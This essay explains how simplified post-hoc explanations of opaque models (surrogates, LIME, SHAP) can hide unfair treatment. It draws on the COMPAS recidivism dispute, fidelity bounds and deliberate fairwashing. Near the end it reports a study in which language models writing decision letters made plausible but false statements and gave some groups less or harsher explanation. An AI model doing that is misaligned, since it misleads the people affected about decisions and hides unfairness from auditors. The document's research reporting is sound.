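# How simplified explanations of complex algorithms can hide unfair decisions

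## Opaque models, simple summaries and the feeling of understanding

Banks, courts, exam boards and hospitals use statistical models to help make many of their decisions about people. Some of these models are opaque, or black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the input leads to the decision, either because the owner keeps the model secret or because it contains too many calculations to hold in mind. The institution usually still has to explain the decision to somebody, and its explanation is far simpler than the model and can be easy to follow but wrong. Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether such explanations help people notice unfair treatment or make it harder to notice.

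Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year and owes £15,000 applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model gives her application a score of 36, the bank lends only at 50 and above, and she receives a letter with a one-sentence explanation that her debts are too high for her income. The sentence is easy to understand, but it is harder to work out what would make it true. The bank may mean that its model contains a rule about debt, that the model turns down most people with debts like hers, that debt lowered her score more than anything else did, or that she would have got the loan if she had owed less. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A clerk may also have picked the sentence from a list because it is the sort of thing banks write. In that case it is a pseudo-explanation, which reads like an explanation of the decision but does not report what produced it, even if her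 debts really are too high.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Suppose the bank had used a points table instead. An income of at least £25,000 earns two points, debts below a third of income earn three, five years at the same address earn one, and the bank lends to anyone with at least four. The applicant gets three points, two for her income and one for having lived at the same address for ten years. She can check the sum and see that smaller debts would have given her six. The table is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each decision, so it needs no separate explanation. It may still be unfair. For instance, the point for staying at one address disadvantages recent immigrants, but the applicant can see that rule and object to it.

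If the model is opaque, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Demand for such methods grew with the use of opaque models. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the US military research agency DARPA, observes that managers can understand a simple formula and justify its results to shareholders and regulators, but can no longer do so with deep neural networks. Four kinds of post-hoc explanation are common.

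A global surrogate is a small model that imitates the large one across all applicants. The bank runs its opaque model on, say, 1,000 past applications, records its output for each, and trains a small model to reproduce those outputs, without using data on who repaid. The result might be a single rule, "refuse when debts exceed 40 per cent of income", which the bank then presents as an explanation of the opaque model.

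LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one person. The method makes up several hundred variants of her file, with a little more debt in one and a little less income in another, obtains the opaque model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the notation of Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

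$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the opaque model $f$, $\pi_x$ gives the most weight to variants close to the real file $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For the loan applicant, the fitted $g$ might subtract four points for each extra £1,000 of debt and add one for each extra £1,000 of income.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint prize among players. The players here are the inputs, and the prize is the difference between her score and the average score. Input $j$ receives

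$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's average score among people who share her values on the inputs in $S$. With only two inputs the sum is short. Say the average applicant scores 60, people with her income average 70, people with her debts average 30, and she, with both, scores 36. Income is worth +10 if it enters the calculation before debt and +6 if it enters after, so it gets 8. Debt is worth −30 before income and −34 after, so it gets −32. Together they make −24, exactly the distance from 60 to 36. LIME and SHAP are both feature attributions: they assign each input a share of the credit or blame for an output.

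A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The usual recipe searches for an altered file $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

so that the model's score for the altered file comes close to the wanted score $y'$ while the file itself changes as little as possible; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. If the pattern that LIME found holds far enough, the applicant would have got the loan with debts of £11,500. She would also have got it with an income of £44,000. Both statements are true, and the bank chooses which one goes into the letter.

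### Fidelity, faithfulness and the approval gap

The standard way to grade a surrogate is by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates:

$$\text{fidelity}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]$$

If the debt rule matches the opaque model on 920 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 0.92. The rule is wrong about what the model decided for the other 80 people, and nobody can tell from the score who they are.

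Even a summary with a fidelity of 1 can give the wrong reasons for a model's decisions. Suppose a second bank's model marks people down for their postcode and ignores debt, but people in the marked-down postcodes happen to carry more debt. A rule about debt could match the model's decisions for most applicants, yet give nearly all of them a reason that played no part. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the decision, which matching outputs does not guarantee.

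An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds like a good reason to the person reading it, without being faithful to how the model reached its result. Suppose an applicant receives a letter giving her debts as the reason for her score. Someone with access to the model can test whether this is faithful by changing only the debts in her file and running the model again. If the score stays the same, debt was not the reason. Testing plausibility only requires asking people whether they find the explanation convincing. The applicant cannot run the model, so she can judge only plausibility, and her debts sound like a good reason.

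Neither measure is about fairness. For that the simplest quantity is the approval gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{approval gap}=\bigl|\,P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)\,\bigr|$$

$\hat{Y}=1$ stands for an approval and $A$ for the group. If the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Researchers call this gap the demographic parity difference, and a gap of zero demographic parity. A gap is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove unfairness, since the groups may differ in ways that affect repayment. Other criteria, such as equal approval rates among people who would repay, can lead to a different conclusion. A gap of zero does not prove that the bank is fair either. Popoola and Sheppard give the hypothetical case of two applicants who differ only in their group and are treated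 unequally, because the model counts debt more heavily against one of them, even though both get the loan.

### The dilemma

Now suppose the bank's model adds up the outputs of five hundred decision trees, each with its own branching questions about the file. The bank can publish a short rule, or the three inputs that mattered most. The applicant can follow that summary, but it may misdescribe the model, in general or just in her case. The bank could instead publish all five hundred trees, which describe the model exactly, but she cannot follow them, and for practical purposes neither can the loan officer.

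Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity, although the two often occur together. Mueller and colleagues borrow computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between algorithms that are confidential and algorithms that experts understand well but that are too complex for a layperson. Publishing a confidential model ends the secrecy, and if the model turns out to be a points table, it also resolves the dilemma. A model made of five hundred trees would still be too complex for a layperson after publication. The bank could avoid the dilemma by using a points table from the start, but whether this would reduce accuracy is disputed.

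Defenders of summaries can fairly reply that every explanation leaves things out, and that it can do so without misdescribing anything. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking damaged his lungs omits nearly all of the biochemistry but still tells him something true and useful. This seems right, so a summary should be judged by whether it will lead people who rely on it to false conclusions, not by how simple it is.

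*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as the ability to make correct inferences about a thing, including what would have happened had things been different. By that standard, the bank's sentence works if the applicant can correctly predict how paying off £3,500 would change her score. It fails if she pays and then receives a similar letter.

### What people take themselves to understand

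The ability comes with a feeling of having grasped something, but Ylikoski argues that this feeling is only a fallible sign of the ability. The best-known evidence is a series of twelve studies that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They found that people think they understand how things work better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

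Participants first learned to rate their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used sample explanations of a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the next steps. Participants wrote out how four of the items work, as a causal chain without gaps, then answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and finally read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again at several points during these steps.

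Ylikoski describes a strong drop at each new rating, and participants who were shocked at their own ignorance. Later researchers calculated from two of the studies that the effect was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49). Ratings hardly moved when the questions concerned capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not account for the result. Keil's explanation is partly that people confuse levels of understanding. Someone who knows that brakes slow a car feels that they also understand the brake lines and pads, about which they know nothing. People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't.

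It is now less clear how much of the fall comes from people discovering gaps in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings dropped for all six, which is odd if the exercise works by showing people what they don't know about the device they explained. Ratings of this kind also tend to start high and fall when simply repeated, so two further experiments added a group that only copied out a text. Wilson notes that this group's ratings fell too, though by less than those of the people who had to explain. Wilson also raises regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people repeat them. Part of the original drop may therefore come from the procedure, but the rest still supports the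 main point that trying to explain something lowers people's estimates of their own understanding more than repetition does.

A more important limit for the bank's letter is that these experiments measured how well people thought they understood zippers before anyone had explained one to them. They show that people can overestimate how well they understand something, but not that a short explanation causes this.

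### From a simple account to an unfair decision

One hypothesis connecting these pieces is that a simple account of an opaque model gives people a feeling of understanding, which leads them to look less closely, so unfair treatment stays in place. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold.

The claim that simple explanations produce a feeling of understanding is fairly credible. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants pairing instructions, not an account of radio waves. "The model weighs your debts against your income" likewise describes what the model is for rather than how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion could grow when people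 trust the source or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and a letter from a bank can easily lead to both. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that AI explanations raise people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on the understanding they can demonstrate.

Experts may also be prone to the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field, though not everyday topics. This is a little worrying if the person reading the summary is an auditor. In Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment with 255 students, those who reasoned more analytically showed less of the illusion.

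The claim that a feeling of understanding makes people scrutinize less has good arguments behind it, but the evidence is thinner. Keil proposed that the sense of understanding signals to people that they know enough and can stop searching. Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* builds on this idea and argues that anyone who can give a belief system an exaggerated sense of clarity can get people to stop inquiring too early. This can also happen without a manipulator, because the bank's own staff may believe their summary.

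If the feeling of understanding stops people from inquiring further, then showing them the gaps in their understanding should make them more open to other views, but the findings on this conflict. Meyers and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people who had failed to explain an economic issue shifted their opinions more towards those of professional economists than towards those of the general public. But in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), a graduate thesis at MIT, participants who first had to explain a policy changed their position less in response to a persuasive message than participants who did not. Both studies measured changes of opinion, which is different from checking a decision. A direct test would give people a flawed decision, with or without a simple explanation, and count how many find the flaw.

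The last link, from weak scrutiny to lasting unfairness, depends on who examines the decisions. An applicant sees only her own decision, so however suspicious she is, she cannot calculate an approval gap across many. Scrutiny by regulators, judges, journalists and the bank's own staff matters most, because they can ask for the other files. Unfair treatment can also survive when people see through the simple account, because the model is a trade secret, the law gives no right to challenge it, or an appeal costs more than the loan is worth. A case therefore supports the hypothesis only if someone with the power to check accepted the simple account and did not investigate further.

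## COMPAS: rival simple accounts of a secret risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial scoring system that American courts and corrections departments use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Northpointe, the company that sells it (now called equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. Judges, journalists and researchers have therefore had to rely on simple accounts of it, some of which contradict one another.

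Staff fill in a questionnaire from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, none of the 137 questions is about race, but some cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide who stays in jail before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012, and judges there also see the scores at sentencing.

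### What Loomis could check

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS bar chart that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its measures. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. But the judge cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

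Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that a score built on group statistics denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. On secrecy, the court answered that he had seen the same printout as the judge and could check its list of 21 questions and answers, one of which recorded twelve earlier arrests. It conceded that the printout did not explain how the program turned answers into scores. For that explanation it relied on Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as drug use and criminal associates. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses sex, but the court found that using it made the scores more accurate.

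Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every background report that contains a score must have written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

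Being able to check the answers is less useful than the court implied. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because, without the weights, he could not show that the error had affected his score.

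The simple account did not fool the Wisconsin justices into thinking they understood COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, and the court then refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The justices could have found out more but did not. Still, they seem to have relied less on a feeling of understanding than on the trial judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

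### ProPublica's count of errors

ProPublica had published its investigation two months before the ruling. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes two quite different analyses, which later writers often treat as one.

One was a count. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched people assessed before trial to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". For the two largest groups among the 7,214 people with enough follow-up, the results were:

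| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Making this table doesn't require knowing how COMPAS works. The same figures also give something like an approval gap of 24 percentage points, since 65 per cent of white defendants got a low score, compared with 41 per cent of black defendants.

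Northpointe rejected the charge of bias by using a different definition of fairness, one that concerns the bottom row. A medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who got one were arrested again. The two positions are compatible as arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of a group arrested again, PPV the share of its higher-risk scores that proved right, FPR the share of people not arrested again who still got a higher-risk score, and FNR the share of people arrested again who got a low one. Then

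$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In Broward County $p$ was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so the first fraction is 1.06 for one group and 0.65 for the other. Because these values differ, a score that makes some mistakes and has the same PPV in both groups cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased. Even so, 45 per cent of the black defendants who were not rearrested had been scored as higher risk, as the top row shows. The dispute is over whether that is unfair when the groups' arrest rates differ. It is harder to settle because arrests are not the same as crimes, and uneven policing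 would distort $p$ itself.

### The regression as a surrogate

ProPublica's other analysis was a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The outcome was whether a person received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age bracket, number of earlier offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person was arrested again in the next two years. ProPublica reported, based on the weight on race, that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

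That percentage is a simplification. It fits a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and does not reoffend. Under the published weights, his chance of a higher score is 18 per cent if he is white and 26 per cent if he is black. For a man under 25 with five earlier offences, the chances are 76 and 83 per cent, so he is only about 10 per cent more likely to get a higher score if he is black.

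The regression is a surrogate model, because ProPublica fitted it to COMPAS's outputs. ProPublica was looking for a disparity, not trying to copy the formula, and wrote that race was "predictive" of a higher score, which is true of the data. It is a short step from there to the claim that COMPAS counts race, or something close to race, against people. One of the regression's other inputs shows why that step is unsafe. A new arrest within two years has an even larger weight than being black, and COMPAS cannot have used it, because it had not happened yet. It gets a weight because people who were later arrested differed in other ways that COMPAS did pick up. The weight on race could have the same origin. (Researchers who study how summaries mislead have since made COMPAS data one of their standard tests.)

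### Rebuilding the formula from its scores

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors suspected that the missing ingredient was age. Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as a sum, without the values of the weights:

$$-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{work and education}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) by looking at people who had no criminal record before their current arrest. Someone with no record whose other answers are also as favourable as possible should have the lowest score possible at their age. If the formula is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie along a straight line.

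The lowest violence score at each age falls by about 0.2 points a year until 22, by 0.07 a year until about 35, and by less and less after that. The lowest scores for general reoffending also follow a curve, though it bends less sharply. ProPublica's regression had only three age brackets, so it treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. The median black defendant in the data was 27 when scored, and the median white defendant was 33. If black defendants were also younger within each bracket, the regression may have attributed the effect of that age difference to race.

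The team then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference to the prediction error. For the general score, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had a typical error of 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it. The team concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

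This seriously weakens the regression as evidence that COMPAS uses race, but it does not show that COMPAS is free of proxies for race. The team had none of the answers to the twelve questions about work and education or the ten about drugs and alcohol, and their models explained the remaining scores poorly. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS may rely on questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. Their 2018 draft also misdescribed ProPublica's regression, criticising it for treating age as a straight line, but the published paper correctly describes the age brackets. Because ProPublica had put its data and code online, others could detect this sort of mistake.

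They also found that, after accounting for age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. One man with 22 earlier arrests, and charges that included robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. That may be a typing error or a feature of the formula, but either way it is hard to reconcile with the account that the Wisconsin court took from Northpointe's guide, in which the scores depend mostly on criminal history. The finding about criminal history is shaky, though, because a clearer link began to appear when the team counted arrests instead of charges, as Northpointe said they should.

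In its answer on age, Northpointe objected that Rudin, Wang and Coker had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one, since the guide was written for practitioners. They report this objection in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and reply that the description was an equation. Practitioners have no means of telling that an equation is informal, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had relied on an earlier edition of the same guide.

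Rudin and colleagues do not dispute ProPublica's count of errors, but they deny that it proves unfairness. They tried a rule that predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. It too wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, by about 10 percentage points, because the black defendants tended to be younger. They add that ProPublica must have thought it fair to use age and criminal history, or it would not have controlled for them in the regression. That argument seems weak to me, since one can control for age to see what other factors matter without approving of its use.

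The gap for COMPAS was also about twice as large, at 21 points, so age alone does not explain it. However, the team notes that a simple model using age and earlier offences does just as badly on this measure.

### Replacing the explanation with a rule

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats ProPublica's regression as one example of a general fault. A surrogate that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the opaque model unnecessary, and one that doesn't can mislead in the same ways as the bank's rule about debt. A surrogate could accurately reproduce a model's predictions with the rule "arrest, because this person is black" even though the model used only age and criminal record. Rudin would call such surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

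The argument is convincing against surrogate models but does not cover every post-hoc explanation. A statement such as "With two fewer arrests your score would have been 4" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. But checking it requires running COMPAS, which defendants cannot do.

Rudin's practical objections apply even to a perfectly accurate score. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to add it, and may not know that it is missing. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. Rudin calculates that if one answer in a hundred is wrong, more than half of 130-item questionnaires will contain a mistake. This overstates the danger to the score itself, because the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. At the same error rate, about 23 per cent of people would have a mistake among those.

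The proposed remedy is to use an interpretable model in the first place. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule list that a program called CORELS found by searching for if-then patterns in the data, and reports that the two are equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues give a list from the same program, which predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 19 or 20;
- anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences;
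- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. They do not recommend using it, but a defendant like Loomis could see at once that the third line applied to him and which fact he would have to disprove. Rudin sees money as the main obstacle, because a company can hardly charge for each use of such a short rule. The German credit bureau SCHUFA, however, has since moved to a points table.

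### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested an even simpler model on the Broward data. It used only age and the number of previous convictions, and its predictions were correct for 66.8 per cent of defendants, against 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. Neither result is impressive, because predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been correct for 55 per cent.

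In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid attributed to COMPAS play no part in the risk score, and that Dressel and Farid had not tested their model on an independent sample. The first objection is fair but does not help COMPAS much, since even a model with 26 inputs should beat one with two. The second matters more because a model fitted to Broward County data has an advantage there over a score built elsewhere. Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise predicted as well as COMPAS. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but they found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets, which supports keeping statistical models but does not justify keeping them secret.

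COMPAS is a poor test of whether complex models predict better than simple ones. Northpointe describes it as a regression with a small number of inputs, so it may be opaque only because it is secret. Studies that train simple rules and complex machine-learning models on the same criminal records provide better evidence. Rudin and colleagues cite several, some by other research groups, in which the complex models did no better.

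This is to be expected with criminal records, because the data come in columns that already mean something, such as age and number of arrests, and leave few hidden patterns for a complex model to find. Whether someone is arrested also depends on chance and on events that no file contains, which limits how well any model can predict it. Rudin found much the same when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve their predictions by more than that.

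The case is weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing them. The evidence on criminal records dates from 2020 or earlier, so it does not rule out that a newer opaque model would do better. Accuracy can also decay as populations change. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report on a New Mexico jail, gives this as the reason for testing COMPAS again. Anyone with suitable data can retest a published rule, but retesting a secret one requires the cooperation of someone who has the scores.

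Two equally accurate models can also treat the same person differently. If each is right about 65 people in 100, they could in principle disagree about as many as 70 of the 100. Because of this possibility, called predictive multiplicity, replacing COMPAS with a rule list could leave the number of mistakes unchanged but move them to different people. Rudin and her co-authors see it as an opportunity, because one of the many equally accurate models may be both simple and fairer.

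### Unfairness that people can see

The CORELS list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will offend and that his twin sister will not. Any reader can see that the rule treats the sexes differently, and a court could decide whether to allow it. The racial disparity is not visible from the list alone. Black defendants in Broward County were younger and had longer records, so a rule based on age and earlier offences wrongly flags more of them. To see this, a reader would have to know those facts about the county or count the errors as ProPublica did.

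The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova raises this problem in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin's team. She argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in an opaque one. Rudin and colleagues answer that it would be much easier in many real cases. They also doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. If they are right about ProPublica, publishing the formula might have prevented a mistaken accusation against COMPAS, but it might also have meant that nobody counted the errors.

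## Accurate-looking summaries that hide unfair treatment

ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because it had the scores. An auditor who asks a bank about its model may get only a surrogate model, a simpler approximation of the original, and a figure for how closely the two match.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The bank's opaque model approves 600 people in group A and 30 in group B. The bank shows an auditor a one-rule surrogate, "approve anyone whose debts are below 40 per cent of income". The rule matches the model's decision for everyone in group A. In group B it approves the same 30 people and another 35 whom the model refused.

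| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 600 of 900 (66.7%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36.7 points |
| Surrogate | 600 of 900 (66.7%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 1.7 points |

The surrogate is wrong about 35 people in 1,000, so its fidelity is 96.5 per cent. Half of the people whom the bank refused in group B satisfy the rule it published, but an auditor who sees only the rule and the fidelity figure would conclude that the bank treats the two groups almost alike.

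### How far the approval gap can be off

A surrogate can get a group's approval rate wrong only where it disagrees with the model about people in that group. At worst, all of its disagreements fall there. If the group makes up a share $s$ of all applicants, then

$$\bigl|P(g=1\mid B)-P(f=1\mid B)\bigr|\;\le\;P(g\neq f\mid B)\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{s}$$

In the example, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 3.5 per cent of applicants, and the smaller group makes up 10 per cent of applicants. The surrogate's error in that group's approval rate can therefore be at most 0.035 divided by 0.10, or 35 points, and it reaches this limit. For group A the limit is only 3.9 points. If a group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, even a surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity can misstate the group's approval rate by up to 50 points. The limit for the smaller group also applies to the error in the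 approval gap between the two groups.

How much the gap shifts depends on the direction of the mistakes. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that the surrogate's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting a wrongful approval as +1 and a wrongful refusal as −1. In the example, the average error is 0 in group A and +0.35 in group B, so the gap shrinks by 35 points. If the 35 mistakes in group B had been 18 wrongful approvals and 17 wrongful refusals, the gap would have shifted by only one point, even though the surrogate would still have been wrong about 35 people.

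### Uneven explanations without bad intent

Nobody has to plan any of this. A method that looks for the highest overall fidelity gains little from getting a small group right.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four public datasets covering incomes in the US census, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and rearrests. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate, then compared each method's average fidelity with its fidelity for the group where fidelity was lowest. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points with LIME and from 0 to 13.5 with the global surrogates.

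The high figures are exceptions. Leaving SHAP aside, fidelity for the worst-served group was within 2 points of the average in 19 of the 24 combinations of dataset, model and method. Four of the other five involved the law students, whom the dataset divides into five racial groups of very unequal size. The mistakes also tended to cancel out. When LIME explained the neural network trained on census data, its fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points, but its average error, which is what shifts the approval gap, differed by only 0.8. Ordinary surrogates thus seem more likely to misinform individuals than to hide a large approval gap.

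When the team shortened LIME's and SHAP's explanations of the intensive-care model by limiting them to fewer inputs, the gap in fidelity between the sexes grew. This is a problem because short explanations are the ones people can follow. Training the explanation method to do better for the worst-served group narrowed the gaps on some datasets but rarely closed them. Making the opaque model fairer helped more on the law student data, where the average gap between racial groups in one surrogate's fidelity fell from 7.4 points to 0.8.

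In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation identifies the inputs that matter, which is closer to faithfulness. They slightly changed every input outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the explanation had missed an important input. The size of this change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, 7 of them involving neural networks. Across all their measures of quality, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, whereas chance would produce about eight. The problem is probably real, although most comparisons did not show it.

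The two teams got different results for SHAP because they used different measures. Balagopalan and colleagues found no difference between groups when SHAP used all the inputs, while Dai and colleagues found it one of the most uneven of their six methods. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's score, as they did for the loan applicant, so SHAP matches the output perfectly for everyone. But it can still credit the wrong inputs, and do so more often for one group.

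Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where a model diagnoses patients using irrelevant facts such as their postcode. The model's explanations reveal this for men but wrongly list fever and heart rate as the reasons for women's diagnoses. Doctors therefore learn to distrust the model's diagnoses of men but keep accepting its bad diagnoses of women.

Later work found similar differences in language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025) applied six feature attribution methods to five small language models. Some of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". The faithfulness of the explanations still differed by gender, even for models trained only on balanced data, so the team mainly blamed the explanation methods.

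Institutions can also use a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into a readable letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write such letters for people with unfavourable results in four datasets on credit, employment and education. The letters were less faithful for some groups because certain values, more common in those groups' files, led the models to make plausible but false statements. When the prompt included a protected trait such as sex or race, some groups also got less explanation or a more negative tone. Using a more faithful model removed the differences in faithfulness, and leaving the trait out of the prompt removed most of the other differences. The five models were not the newest, so the differences in faithfulness may already be shrinking.

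### Fairwashing

An institution can also deliberately choose a surrogate that makes an unfair model appear fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and investigated whether short rule lists could closely match an unfair model while showing a much smaller approval gap.

On census data, where the favourable decision was a prediction of high income, the model's gap between men and women was 13 points. The team found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A tool that ranks inputs by influence put sex second for the model and last for the rule list. On ProPublica's Florida data, the gap between black and white defendants was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list, but the two agreed on only 74.8 per cent of defendants, so a competent auditor would probably reject the rule list as a summary.

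It was easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. The team looked at 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had predicted to have low incomes and for whom there was a noticeable gap among similar people. For each woman, there was a rule list that matched the model's prediction and showed no gap among the people most like her.

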